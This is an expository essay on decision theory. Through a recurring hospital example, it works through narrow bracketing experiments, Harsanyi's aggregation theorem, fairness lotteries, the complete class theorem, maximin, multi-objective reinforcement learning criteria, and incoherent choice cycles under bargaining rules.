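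They also ran a version with real payoffs one-fiftieth the size. They told 126 participants that one in ten of them would play the gambles for money, and added a third decision with only positive outcomes so that nobody would lose money overall. Of the participants, 60% still chose the dominated pair, and only 6% chose the pair that dominated it.

The students' choices also imply conflicting prices for avoiding risk. The gamble on losses is the gamble on gains with $1,000 taken off every outcome, so the two are equally risky. By taking the sure $240, a student gave up $10 on average to avoid the risk. The same student then accepted the risk in the second decision, where avoiding it would have cost nothing on average. Choosing the gamble on gains and the sure loss instead would have left the student with the same risk and $10 more.

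### Who can safely choose separately

Rabin and Weizsäcker (2009), in *Narrow Bracketing and Dominated Choices*, show that this can happen to almost anyone who brackets narrowly. Their proof uses a gamble's certainty equivalent, the sure amount a person finds exactly as good as the gamble. The gamble's risk premium is its average payoff minus its certainty equivalent.

Suppose a narrow bracketer's utility is the square root of the money a decision brings in. An even chance of $0 or $100 has a certainty equivalent of $25, so its risk premium is also $25. Adding $300 to both outcomes raises the certainty equivalent to about $348.20 and lowers the risk premium to about $1.80. This person would choose a sure $26 over the first gamble, but would choose the second gamble over a sure $348.

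Their two choices together bring in either $326 or $426, with equal probability. The opposite choices would have brought in $348 or $448, so the person is certain to end up $22 worse off, even though their preferences within each decision are coherent.

The construction works whenever adding a fixed sum to a gamble changes its risk premium, provided the person always prefers more money, can compare any two gambles, and has a certainty equivalent for each. The person doesn't have to maximise expected utility. The maximum loss such a pair of decisions can cause is at least as large as the change in the premium.

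Among people who maximise expected utility, only those with constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) can always make independent choices separately without ending up with a worse combination. Their utility is either linear in money or an exponential function such as −e^(−rx), where x is the amount of money and r is a positive number. In the exponential case, an independent gamble elsewhere multiplies the expected utility of every option in the current decision by the same positive number, because the exponential of a sum is the product of the exponentials, so the gamble can't change which option is best.

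This exception covers only independent gambles. Rabin and Weizsäcker note that if the gambles can depend on the same events, a narrow bracketer can in general avoid dominated combinations only by being risk-neutral, that is, by valuing every dollar equally. They derive this from a betting theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti. So the argument for fixed prices holds here almost exactly as its defenders state it. An agent that makes every decision separately, and whose results add up, needs such prices to be sure of avoiding waste.

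Rabin and Weizsäcker consider a person who gives some weight to the utility of total earnings and the rest to the utility of each decision by itself. Unless the utility function has constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), some pair of independent decisions still leads this person to a dominated combination, however small the weight on separate decisions.

### How often people do it

Rabin and Weizsäcker repeated the two decisions with 190 people, mostly students, at University College London. They replaced the original amounts with £2.40, £7.50 and £10, so choosing the dominated pair cost a participant 10p. They paid everyone £22 for taking part and emailed them about this fee a day in advance, to make losses from it feel more real.

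| Version | Participants | Chose the dominated pair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two decisions, real payoffs | 53 | 28% |
| Two decisions, hypothetical payoffs | 44 | 34% |
| Two decisions, hypothetical payoffs 100 times larger | 48 | 54% |
| One decision among the four combinations, real payoffs | 45 | 0% |

The difference between real and hypothetical payoffs at the small scale wasn't statistically significant, but the fall from 28% to zero was. Payoffs were real in both versions, so the natural explanation is that participants hadn't combined the two decisions for themselves.

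Rabin and Weizsäcker also surveyed a representative sample of the US population, using hypothetical payoffs in dollars. They analysed 2,543 choices by 1,130 people. The survey repeated Tversky and Kahneman's pair and added three new ones, in which the dominated combination costs more. The last two columns show how many people chose that combination.

| First decision | Second decision | Average cost | Two decisions | Four combinations |
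| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gain $240, or a 25% chance of $1,000 | Lose $750, or a 75% chance of losing $1,000 | $10 | 66% | 6% |
| Nothing, or an even chance of losing $500 or winning $600 | Lose $500, or an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing | $50 | 50% | 29% |
| Gain $1,500, or an even chance of $1,000 or $2,100 | Lose $500, or an even chance of losing $1,000 or nothing | $50 | 50% | Not tested |
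| Gain $850, or an even chance of $100 or $1,600 | Lose $650, or an even chance of losing $1,550 or winning $100 | $75 | 40% | About 3% |

Narrow bracketing can't explain the 29% in the second row, because those people saw all four combinations side by side and still picked a dominated one. Rabin and Weizsäcker say they have no good explanation. In the other two pairs they tested both ways, showing the combinations removed most of the mistakes.

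By one statistical estimate, people made about 89% of the survey decisions with narrow brackets. The estimate assumes that everyone has the same utility function, which is surely false, so the exact figure deserves caution. A separate calculation allows preferences to differ in any way, as long as everyone prefers more money. In the two survey groups it compares, broad bracketers could account for at most a third of the choices. People with better mathematical skills or more education weren't significantly less likely to choose dominated combinations.

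These experiments are strong evidence that people make a mistake when combining decisions. They don't measure how much people lose by it in ordinary life, because Rabin and Weizsäcker designed the pairs to expose the mistake and didn't study how often such pairs arise naturally.

### Combining some decisions but not others

People may also combine some of their decisions and leave others separate. Ke and Zhang (2026) model this case in *Decision Making Under Multidimensional Risk*. A person in their model sorts sources of income into groups, works out a certainty equivalent for the total income from each group, and adds up the certainty equivalents. Narrow bracketing puts every source in its own group, and broad bracketing puts all sources in one group. They prove that merging groups makes dominated choices easier to avoid.

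Their model also suggests a way to detect bracketing without a dominated choice. Suppose a person with square-root utility has two independent sources of income, each with an even chance of paying $0 or $100. Judged separately, each source is worth $25, for a total of $50. A single source with the same distribution of total income would pay $0 with probability 1/4, $100 with probability 1/2 and $200 with probability 1/4. The same person would value it at about $73.

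A broad bracketer wouldn't pay to replace the two sources with the single one, since the chances of each total are the same either way. In Ke and Zhang's model, anyone who strictly prefers to receive the same risky income from a single source must judge at least some sources separately.

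## Choosing between a sure option and a lottery

The hospital can't run half of plan A alongside half of plan C, but it can toss a fair coin and run A on heads and C on tails. This would save five children and five old people on average, one more of each than plan B = (4, 4). So a critic could argue that choosing B is wasteful even for a hospital with one ward and one menu.

Whether the critic is right depends on what the two numbers measure. So far they have been counts of survivors, but they could also be the utilities of two people, or one agent's utilities in two possible states of the world. The argument for keeping B is very different under each interpretation, even though the arithmetic is the same.

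### When the numbers count survivors

Every coin toss ends in plan A or plan C. With utility √x + √y, each of those plans scores 3.16, so the toss has an expected utility of 3.16. Plan B scores 4, so the hospital keeps it. The hospital would even choose a plan certain to save three of each over the toss, because that plan scores 3.46.

These preferences satisfy every axiom of the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) lists four: completeness, transitivity, continuity and independence. The first two are the familiar conditions, applied to lotteries. Continuity means that if X is better than Y and Y is better than Z, then some lottery between X and Z is better than Y and another is worse. Independence means that if X is better than Y, then giving each the same chance of being replaced by Z doesn't change which is better.

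Suppose there is a 50% chance that a fire will stop the hospital from carrying out any plan, so that nobody survives. B's expected utility falls from 4 to 2 and the coin's falls from 3.16 to 1.58, so B is still preferred. The preference stays the same for any third outcome with a probability below 1, because that outcome contributes the same amount to both expected utilities.

Independence requires the hospital to keep B. Choosing B is the same as choosing a coin toss that leads to B on both heads and tails. The hospital prefers B to A, so replacing B with A on heads makes the toss worse. It also prefers B to C, so replacing B with C on tails makes the toss worse again. The result is the coin toss between A and C. An agent that satisfies independence and prefers B to each of the other plans must therefore prefer B to any lottery between them, however many people the lottery saves on average.

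### Linear in probabilities

Expected utility is linear in probabilities. If the hospital has a chance p of saving ten children and otherwise saves nobody, its expected utility is 3.16p. Raising p by ten percentage points adds about 0.32, whatever p was to begin with.

The axioms don't require utility to be linear in goods, so each extra child saved need not add the same amount of utility. They constrain how an agent ranks lotteries once its outcomes have utilities, and under them "four children survive" and "ten children survive" are just different outcomes. The table compares two ways of saving the same average number of children when no old people are at stake.

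| Average number of children saved | Utility of saving that number for certain | Expected utility of a chance of saving all ten |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 1.58 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 2.24 | 1.58 |
| 7.5 | 2.74 | 2.37 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

Unlike the middle column, the last column rises in equal steps. For an agent with a fixed price per child, the two columns would match, and a coin toss between A and C would be just as good as saving five of each for certain.

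Lotteries also help with the earlier problem that we can find prices to support almost any choice if we're free to rescale the goods after seeing it. An observer can work out the hospital's scale from its choices between lotteries, before the hospital sees the three plans. Suppose the hospital is indifferent between saving four children for certain and a two-thirds chance of saving nine. If saving nobody has a utility of 0, saving nine children has 1.5 times the utility of saving four, as on the square-root scale. More questions like this would fill in the rest of the scale. On this scale, B is (2, 2) and the coin averages (1.58, 1.58), so B is better on both.

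### Values that an agent is risk-averse about

The Armstrong–Nisan theorem, which uses coin tosses to make the set of policies convex, doesn't count against B. *A fungibility theorem* assumes that the agent wants the highest possible expected amount of each good when nothing else is at stake, and the hospital doesn't want this. With no old people at stake, it would rather save four children for certain than have a 50% chance of saving ten, although the gamble saves five on average.

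A commenter on the post gave the example of a person who lives for a number of days equal to the smaller of their food and water supplies, plus a thousandth of each. With 100 units of each, they live for just over 100 days. With 1,000 units of one and none of the other, they live for one day. If chance decides which resource they get 1,000 units of, they get an average of 500 units of each but still live for only one day.

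Someone replied that a person who is risk-averse about a value can instead maximise the expectation of a rescaled version of it, such as its logarithm. This works for the hospital with utility √x + √y, because we can rescale the number of children without considering the number of old people. It doesn't work for food and water, because extra food is worth almost nothing to someone who has no water. The person who suggested rescaling agreed, and gave a utility function that multiplies two values as another case where it fails.

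A hospital that maximises xy shows the difficulty. If the number of old people saved is certain, this hospital is risk-neutral about children, meaning it wants to save as many as possible on average. But B scores 16 and the coin scores 0, because the coin never saves people from both groups at once.

The reply in the thread was that the theorem doesn't apply to agents like this. It covers only agents that maximise the expected amount of one value whenever the expected amounts of the others are the same, even if some policies make the others riskier. One participant doubted that this strong condition holds for things people ordinarily think of as separate values, such as their own happiness and everyone's average happiness. If it fails, a coin toss that raises the expected amount of every good needn't be an improvement.

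### When the numbers are two people's utilities

Suppose now that the plans affect two patients, Ann and Bob. Plan A gives Ann a utility of 10 and Bob a utility of 0, plan C does the reverse, and plan B gives each of them 4. These are von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, which come from each person's own preferences over lotteries. Ann's utility of 4 for plan B means she is indifferent between B and a lottery with a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of C.

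The coin gives Ann a 50% chance of A, so she prefers it to B. Bob prefers it too, because it gives him a 50% chance of C. A hospital that keeps B goes against the wishes of both patients. This conflict didn't arise when the numbers counted survivors, because they contained no information about what anyone thought of gambles.

The economist Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved a theorem about planners who choose for other people. It concerns n people, a planner, a set of outcomes and the lotteries over those outcomes. It has three premises:

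- Each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, with a utility function uᵢ for person i.
- The planner's preferences over lotteries also satisfy these axioms, with a utility function u.
- If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, the planner is indifferent between them too. This condition is called Pareto indifference.

It follows that there are numbers a₁, …, aₙ and b such that, for every outcome x,

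u(x) = a₁u₁(x) + … + aₙuₙ(x) + b.

The planner's utility function is therefore a weighted sum of the people's utilities, plus a constant that makes no difference to any choice.

These premises allow negative weights. Mongin (1994), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*, proves a version in which one set of weights applies to every possible combination of individual utility functions, and shows which conditions determine the signs of the weights. If the planner ranks one lottery at least as high as another whenever everyone does, no weight is negative. If the planner also prefers the first lottery whenever at least one person prefers it and nobody prefers the other, every weight is positive. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call these two requirements together "Ex-Ante Pareto", where "ex ante" means that people judge the lotteries before they know the results.

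The signs of the weights matter for B. Over the three plans and the lotteries between them, a planner with utility √x + √y satisfies Pareto indifference, because no two different lotteries give both Ann and Bob the same expected utilities. Harsanyi's theorem therefore applies, but the weights it gives are negative. At all three plans, √x + √y equals about 7.35 − 0.42(x + y), so a planner who wanted Ann and Bob to do as badly as possible would rank the plans the same way.

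Ex-ante Pareto rules this out, since the coin is better for both patients. Ex-ante Pareto requires positive weights, and no positive weights rank B first. So a planner who prefers B to A and C can't satisfy both ex-ante Pareto and the expected-utility axioms. Even without weights, the two conflict, because independence requires the planner to prefer B to the coin and ex-ante Pareto requires the opposite.

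### Why the weighted sum appears

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk prove the theorem with an example about sharing fruit, and their argument carries over to utilities. In one lottery, heads gives both patients 10 and tails gives both 0. In another, heads gives Ann 10 and Bob 0, and tails does the reverse. Each patient has a 50% chance of 10 in either lottery, so both patients are indifferent between the two, and so is the planner.

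We can set the planner's utility to 0 when both patients get 0. Indifference between the lotteries then means that

u(10, 10) = u(10, 0) + u(0, 10).

The same argument works for any other pair of utilities, so the planner's utility is the sum of a part that depends only on Ann and a part that depends only on Bob.

Ann's part must also rise in proportion to her own utility. She is indifferent between a utility of 4 and a 40% chance of 10. If Bob gets 0 in every case, he is indifferent too, so the planner must be as well. Therefore u(4, 0) is 40% of u(10, 0). The same argument applies to Bob's part, and together the two steps give the weighted sum.

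A planner with utility √x + √y passes the first step but fails the second, since √4 is about 63% of √10. If the utility is xy instead, the planner fails the first step, since u(10, 10) is 100 but u(10, 0) and u(0, 10) are both 0, and passes the second. The proof is easy to follow because it assumes that all these combinations of utilities are possible. Many early proofs made similar assumptions, but Mongin notes that later work showed the theorem holds without such assumptions.

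### Overriding two people who agree

A planner can keep B, satisfy the expected-utility axioms and reject ex-ante Pareto. Such a planner might argue that the coin will lead to either A or C, and that both are worse than B because each leaves one patient with nothing. Ann and Bob agree to the toss only because neither knows who will lose it. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite several writers who accept the Pareto principle for known outcomes but not for uncertain prospects. This weaker principle permits B, since Ann prefers A to B and Bob doesn't. Greaves notes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that someone who values equality of well-being for its own sake has a principled reason to reject ex-ante Pareto.

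This view is reasonable, but it has a serious drawback. It rejects the coin toss even though Ann and Bob both understand the odds, both want it, and nobody else is affected.

Agreement between people counts for less if they disagree about the odds. Suppose the hospital could give both patients 8 for certain, and the coin might be biased. Ann is 90% sure of heads and Bob is 90% sure of tails, so each expects a utility of 9 from the toss and prefers it to 8. But at least one of them must be badly wrong about the coin. The toss always gives them a total of 10, compared with 16 for the sure plan, so no probability of heads would make the toss better for both.

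Mongin and Pivato (2018) describe the general problem of combining two ways to judge social prospects. One respects people's unanimous preferences before the uncertainty is resolved. The other respects their unanimous preferences over final outcomes and has society follow a theory of rational choice. A planner can do both when the probabilities are given, but not in general when people form their own. Harsanyi's theorem fails to extend to that case for essentially the same reason. A planner who keeps B can't justify it by pointing to different beliefs about the probabilities, because everyone agrees that the coin is fair.

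The source of the utilities also matters. Suppose 10 and 4 are levels of well-being, and Ann and Bob each have a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility equal to the square root of their own well-being. Each then values B at 2 and the coin at 1.58. Both patients want B, and a planner who chooses it respects their wishes.

Harsanyi thought that his theorem supported utilitarianism. The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark have used this gap between well-being and von Neumann–Morgenstern utility to object. They argue that he showed only that the planner must add up von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, whereas utilitarians want to add up well-being. Greaves replies that earlier utilitarians never settled on an exact scale for well-being, and that the dispute is therefore mostly about the meaning of a word. The hospital doesn't have to take a side, because it only needs to know whether Ann and Bob prefer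 the coin toss.

*Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* (CEV is a proposal for choosing the goals of an AI) warns that intuitions about how to distribute good things may not be reliable for distributing utility. The essay is right that planners commonly make a mistake when they take the square root of Ann's utility because she gains less from each extra unit of a good. Her utility function already reflects this, so they are counting it twice. But a planner might take the square root for another reason, such as giving priority to whoever is worse off, and the warning doesn't refute that.

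The numbers could also be the utilities of two values that one agent holds, such as its own welfare and its family's. The coin then raises the expected utility of both. The agent has less reason to keep B than a planner does, because its values aren't people who could complain about losing the toss. In the discussion of *A fungibility theorem*, one commenter thought the Armstrong–Nisan theorem was just Harsanyi's theorem with parts of a person in place of people. The reply was that Harsanyi assumes the whole has a utility function, while the Armstrong–Nisan theorem assumes this only for the parts.

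### The value of a fair chance

Another critic of Harsanyi, Diamond (1967), rejects independence instead of ex-ante Pareto. *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* objects that Harsanyi's planner has no reason to give people a fair chance. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, explain the objection with a case in which two patients need a kidney but only one kidney is available. The patients have equal needs, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. Many people think tossing a coin is better than simply giving the kidney to one of them.

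Segal's *Randomization and fairness* puts numbers on this case. Each patient has a utility of 1 with the kidney and 0 without it. Giving it to either patient produces a total utility of 1. With a coin toss, each patient has an expected utility of one half, so the total is still 1. Harsanyi's planner therefore sees no advantage in tossing the coin.

If it's equally good for either patient to get the kidney, independence makes a lottery between them equally good too, whatever the planner's utility function. The hospital with utility √x + √y can't prefer the coin either, since A, C and the coin all score 3.16. *Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* shows more generally that even very weak requirements of fairness in people's chances conflict with independence.

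Diamond's objection doesn't support keeping B over the coin. A hospital that keeps B wants equal results, whereas Diamond wants people to have a fair chance when equal results are impossible. B gives Ann and Bob equal results, and the coin gives them equal and better prospects. Suppose a planner works out each patient's expected utility and then adds the square roots. A scores 3.16, B scores 4 and the coin scores 4.47, so the planner picks B if there is no coin and tosses the coin if there is one. The planner agrees with Ann and Bob about the coin but violates independence, because the planner prefers B to both A and C but prefers a lottery between A and C to B.

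Wei Dai made a related objection to *A fungibility theorem*, which assumes that each value assigns a number to each history of the world and that a lottery is worth the average of those numbers. He wrote that if fairness is one of his values, it may have to be a function of lotteries over histories, because a single history might not be enough to determine how fair a choice was.

One reply was that a history can include the coin toss. Suppose a parent has one piece of candy left and two children, Alice and Bob. "Alice gets the candy because she won a toss" is a different history from "Alice gets the candy because the parent picked her", and the parent can assign the first a higher utility. A utility function over histories can then represent the parent's preference for tossing the coin.

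But this reply creates a problem for the theorem. Convexity requires that tossing a coin between two policies yields exactly the average of what they yield separately, which fails if the toss itself adds value. When a participant pointed this out, another replied that the theorem needs a source of randomness that the agent's values ignore, as though the agent and its coin were outside the world. The proof then works, but only by excluding the kind of fairness that Wei Dai had in mind. Someone later conceded in the thread that the theorem doesn't cover values that depend on the probabilities as well as the results.

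The philosopher John Broome answers Diamond much as the first reply answered Wei Dai. Broome argues that if a fair procedure is valuable, we should include it in our description of the outcome. Bradley and Stefánsson see some truth in this, but say it leaves open how to redescribe the outcomes and whether we can do so without contradiction. Redescription also risks leaving the axioms with little content, because if we can add any feature of a lottery to its outcomes, hardly any pattern of choice will violate independence, just as hardly any behaviour fails to maximise some utility function over complete histories.

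Bradley and Stefánsson explore another solution, in which a half chance of a kidney can be worth more to a patient than half the value of a kidney. Suppose each patient values the kidney at 1 and a half chance of it at 0.6. Tossing a coin is then worth 1.2 in total, while giving the kidney to either patient is worth 1, so a planner who adds up the values to each patient would toss the coin. The patients' preferences now violate expected-utility theory in its usual form. Bradley and Stefánsson find that theories that weight outcomes by their rank from worst to best produce this result only under special assumptions. They prefer a theory in which people can care about chances for their own sake.

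### When the numbers are utilities in two states of the world

Now suppose one doctor is treating one patient, who has one of two strains of an infection. The doctor's own von Neumann–Morgenstern utility for treatment A is 10 if it's the first strain and 0 if it's the second. The utilities for treatment C are the reverse, and the utility for treatment B is 4 either way.

In this case, prices that sum to one are probabilities. If the first strain has probability w, the three expected utilities are the same weighted sums as on the hospital's menu, so B is never best. A doctor who chooses B isn't maximising expected utility with these utilities, whatever they believe about the strain.

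If the 10 and the 4 are utilities, they already include the doctor's attitude to risk. This case is easy to confuse with one in which the numbers count survivors. Suppose A saved ten people if the strain was the first and nobody if it was the second, while B saved four either way. A doctor whose utility was the square root of the number saved would value B at 2 and A at 3.16w, where w is the probability of the first strain. That doctor would choose B whenever w was between about 37% and 63%, and would be maximising expected utility.

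Given either strain, a coin toss between A and C has an expected utility of 5, and the doctor would prefer it to B. Keeping B therefore breaks a dominance principle, that an agent should prefer one option to another if they would do so in every state of the world. The planner who kept B for Ann and Bob could appeal to equality between them. The doctor can't, because the patient has only one of the strains and there is no second person with the other strain who loses out.

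### The complete class theorem

The statistician Abraham Wald proved the complete class theorem, a general result about choices like the doctor's. It applies to an agent that doesn't know which state of the world it is in, but may observe something, such as a test result, whose probability depends on the state. A policy specifies what the agent will do after each possible observation, and can include tossing coins to decide. Each policy has an expected utility in each state.

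Dominance between policies is defined as it was for goods, with the utility in each state replacing the amount of each good. If there are finitely many states, observations and actions, a policy is undominated exactly when it maximises expected utility for some assignment of positive probabilities to the states.

Suppose the doctor has a test that identifies the strain correctly 80% of the time. With three treatments and two possible test results, the doctor has nine policies that don't involve coin tosses. The table shows the five that no other policy among the nine dominates, along with the policy of always choosing B.

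| Policy | Expected utility, first strain | Expected utility, second strain | Probabilities of the first strain at which it is best |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always A | 10 | 0 | 0.8 or more |
| A if the test indicates the first strain, otherwise B | 8.8 | 3.2 | None |
| A if the test indicates the first strain, otherwise C | 8 | 8 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| B if the test indicates the first strain, otherwise C | 3.2 | 8.8 | None |
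| Always C | 0 | 10 | 0.2 or less |
| Always B | 4 | 4 | None |

With the test, the doctor can improve on B without tossing a coin, because choosing A or C according to the result is twice as good in both states. But the second policy in the table shows why the theorem needs coin tosses. None of the other eight policies dominates it, but it isn't best at any probability, so it is an unsupported option like B on the hospital's menu.

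Suppose instead that, with probability 0.4, the doctor ignores the test and chooses A, and otherwise uses the test to choose between A and C. This policy has an expected utility of 8.8 for the first strain and 4.8 for the second, so it dominates the policy that scores 8.8 and 3.2. The theorem would be false if randomised policies were not allowed.

The proof follows that of the Armstrong–Nisan theorem, with states in place of values. Randomised policies make the set of attainable utilities convex, and the weights from the separating hyperplane, scaled to sum to one, are the probabilities. They can all be positive because the set has flat sides and finitely many corners. Conversely, if every state has a positive probability, a policy that dominated the agent's choice would have a higher expected utility, so that choice couldn't have been the best.

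The complete class theorem assumes that the agent already has utilities, and it uses expected utility to value coin tosses within each state. As one commenter on *A fungibility theorem* points out, the theorem gives a reason for having probabilities but assumes that the agent is already an optimiser.

The theorem also doesn't require the agent to act on its own beliefs. A doctor who is 99% sure of the first strain and always chooses C follows an undominated policy, because no other choice does as well against the second strain. Yet by the doctor's own beliefs, C has an expected utility of 0.1 and A has 9.9.

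### Choosing by the worst case

A maximin chooser picks the option with the best worst case. If the doctor can neither run a test nor flip a coin, A and C each have a worst case of 0 and B has a worst case of 4, so a maximin doctor picks B, which no other option on this menu dominates.

If a coin is available, the same maximin doctor chooses the toss over B. The toss has an expected utility of 5 for either strain, so its worst case is 5, which is better than B's. No other mix of the three treatments has a better worst case. The toss also maximises expected utility if the strains are equally likely, as the complete class theorem leads us to expect.

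This assumes that the doctor averages over the coin results before looking for the worst case. A doctor who instead looked for the worst case across every combination of strain and coin result would find that the toss can end with a utility of 0, and would keep B. That choice would violate the dominance principle, since the toss is better than B for each strain.

The maximin doctor who takes the toss satisfies the dominance principle but violates independence. A and C are equally good under maximin because both have a worst case of 0. Independence implies that a toss between them should be no better than either, but the toss has a worst case of 5.

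Any doctor who prefers B to both A and C must violate one of these two conditions, because independence requires the doctor to prefer B to the coin and dominance requires the doctor to prefer the coin to B. This assumes that it doesn't matter whether the coin lands before or after the doctor learns the strain. The doctor violates one of the conditions even if no coin is available, but then choosing B wastes nothing.

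### Averaging before or after scoring

Researchers who train AI systems face the same question when a system has several objectives. In multi-objective reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error from a separate reward for each objective, and its designers may combine the rewards with a nonlinear utility function. They then have to decide whether to average the rewards over many runs and apply the function to the averages ("scalarised expected returns"), or apply the function to each run and average the results ("expected scalarised returns").

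With utility √x + √y, the choice of criterion decides whether B is best.

| Option | Score of the average outcome | Average of the scores |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| B | 4.00 | 4.00 |
| C | 3.16 | 3.16 |
| Coin toss between A and C | 4.47 | 3.16 |

Averaging the scores of the possible outcomes is ordinary expected utility, and it ranks B highest. Scoring the average outcome instead ranks the coin flip highest and violates the independence axiom, as Diamond-style planners do. The two columns would match if the utility function were a weighted sum.

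Scoring the average makes sense when a system repeats a task many times and only the pooled results matter. Over a thousand separate tosses, the average result will almost certainly be very close to (5, 5), and its score close to 4.47. If each run affects different people, or if there is only one run, nobody receives the average, so the designers should score each run.

### What keeping B breaks

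The table gives the result of each reading for an agent that keeps B when a fair coin is available.

| What the two numbers measure | The coin compared with B | What keeping B breaks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Survivors in two groups, with utility √x + √y | Expected utility of 3.16 against 4 | No axiom |
| Utilities of two people, or of two values held by one agent | 5 against 4 for both | Ex-ante Pareto, though the agent can still satisfy every expected-utility axiom |
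| One agent's utilities in two states of the world | 5 against 4 in both states | Dominance across states, and so expected utility with those utilities |

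## Which patterns of choice do show incoherence

Some coherent utility function ranks B first, and others rank A or C first. A critic could say that this makes coherence an empty standard. If a nonlinear utility function can explain any undominated choice, we learn almost nothing about a hospital from the fact that its choice was coherent.

The critic is right about a single choice, where coherence rules out only dominated options. If we stop assuming that more of each good is better, coherence rules out nothing, because a constant utility function fits any choices, as Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*.

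A utility function has to explain every choice the agent makes. Suppose the hospital picks B = (4, 4) when A = (10, 0) and C = (0, 10) are also available, but picks A when only A and B are available. The first choice implies that the hospital ranks B above A, and the second implies the reverse, so no strict ranking fits both. A trader who controls the menu could exploit this. With all three plans available, the hospital pays a small fee to move from A to B. The trader then withdraws C, and the hospital pays another fee to move back to A.

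The hospital might reply that it finds A and B equally good and picked between them at random, so it wouldn't pay the fees. We can test this reply without a trader by making A slightly better on the first day. Suppose the hospital picks B over both C and a version of A that saves eleven children instead of ten, but on the second day still picks the original A over B. The first choice implies that B is at least as good as saving eleven children, and the second implies that saving ten is at least as good as B. No ranking that puts more survivors above fewer can fit both choices, even if it allows ties.

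Another way to deal with ties is to record every option the agent would accept from each menu, instead of only the one it takes. An option the agent would accept counts as at least as good as everything else on that menu, and strictly better than anything there that the agent would refuse. The economist Marcel Richter proved in 1966 that a complete and transitive ranking fits such a record exactly when no chain of these comparisons that includes a strict one leads from an option back to itself. He called this condition the congruence axiom. It doesn't involve prices, and it applies to options of any kind, including indivisible plans.

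### A cycle of supported choices

Let D now stand for a plan that saves six children and six old people. The hospital faces three menus of two plans each. It picks A over D, D over C, and C over A.

| Menu | Choice | Weights on a child that support the choice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A and D | A | 0.6 or more |
| D and C | D | 0.4 or more |
| C and A | C | 0.5 or less |

Prices support each of these choices, but the choices form a cycle. If the hospital starts with A, it will pay a fee to exchange A for C, another to exchange C for D, and another to exchange D for A.

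On a menu of two different options, an undominated option always has supporting prices, because it offers more of at least one good than the other does, and a high enough price on that good gives it the higher total value. So an observer who checks for supporting prices one pair at a time will never detect a cycle among undominated options, however long the cycle is.

Support and coherence are therefore independent. The table gives an example of each combination, assuming every choice reflects a strict preference.

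| | Prices support every choice on its own menu | Some choice has no supporting prices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coherent | D from {A, C, D} and D from {A, D} | B from {A, B, C} and B from {A, B} |
| Incoherent | A from {A, D}, D from {C, D} and C from {A, C} | B from {A, B, C} and A from {A, B} |

Part of the original claim still holds, because choices are coherent if a single strictly positive price vector p supports them on every menu. If every chosen option has the highest total value at p on its menu, then the utility function u(z) = p · z explains all the choices, and it increases in every good. No such p exists for the cycle with D, since the weight on a child would have to be at least 0.6 and at most 0.5.

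Choices can come from coherent preferences even if no single set of prices supports them all. The hospital with utility √x + √y has coherent preferences, but no prices support its choice of B from the first menu. It also picks (8, 2) from one convex menu and (2, 8) from another, and these two choices have different supporting prices.

### Weights that change from menu to menu

In a comment on *A fungibility theorem*, Wei Dai objected that a rule can always pick a Pareto-optimal lottery and still need different weights on different menus.

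The post's author replied that an agent should also consider which menus it is likely to face. Suppose each of the hospital's two convex menus, x + 2y ≤ 12 and 2x + y ≤ 12, has a 50% chance of arriving. If the hospital picks (8, 2) from the first and (2, 8) from the second, it saves five children and five old people on average. With equal fixed weights, it would pick (12, 0) and (0, 12) and save six of each on average. Wei Dai answered that the best weights would then depend on those probabilities, so his point about the procedure still held.

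I think both were right because they were answering different questions. The reply works for an agent that wants the highest expected amount of each value. This hospital doesn't want that, since it gets a utility of 4.24 from (8, 2) and only 3.46 from (12, 0), and it will face only one of the menus.

Wei Dai's objection covers both agents that have a fixed ranking of outcomes and agents that choose by a procedure that doesn't follow one. Only the first kind is sure to be coherent. The hospital is the first kind, because its ranking stays fixed even though its implied prices change from menu to menu.

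Wei Dai's examples were rules for bargaining between two people. One was Nash's rule, which maximises the product of their gains over their fallback, meaning what each would get without a deal. If the fallback never changes, the rule maximises the same nonlinear utility function on every menu, so its choices are coherent.

The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which Wei Dai also mentioned, instead gives each person the same fraction of the most they could gain from the menu, and makes that fraction as large as possible. Suppose Ann gains x and Bob gains y, neither gain can be negative, and both get 0 without a deal.

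| Menu | Nash's rule | Kalai–Smorodinsky rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| x + y ≤ 30 | (15, 15) | (15, 15) |
| 2x + y ≤ 48 and y ≤ 16 | (16, 16) | (18, 12) |

On the second menu, Ann could gain at most 24 and Bob at most 16, and (18, 12) gives each three quarters of their maximum. All four choices are Pareto-optimal and both menus are convex, so each choice has supporting prices. But the choices in the last column fit no ranking that places larger gains above smaller ones. On the second menu, the pair picked (18, 12) over (16, 16), which is better for both people than (15, 15), yet on the first menu they picked (15, 15) over (18, 12).

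Suppose Ann and Bob start with (16, 16) and someone offers them the second menu. They move to (18, 12). If someone then offers them the first menu, they move to (15, 15), and each has one unit less than at the start. Their fallback stayed at 0, and they applied a reasonable rule correctly both times.

Nash's rule has the same weakness when the fallback changes. In an example from the thread, two people buy a lottery ticket together. One ticket is worth 0.66 to the first person and 1.24 to the second, and another is worth 0.64 and 1.86. Their fallback, if they make no deal, is 0.635 and 1. The products of their gains over the fallback are 0.0060 and 0.0043, so they buy the first ticket, largely because the first person hardly cares whether they reach a deal. If that person's fallback fell to 0.6, with the tickets and both people's tastes unchanged, the products would be 0.0144 and 0.0344,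 and the pair would buy the second ticket.

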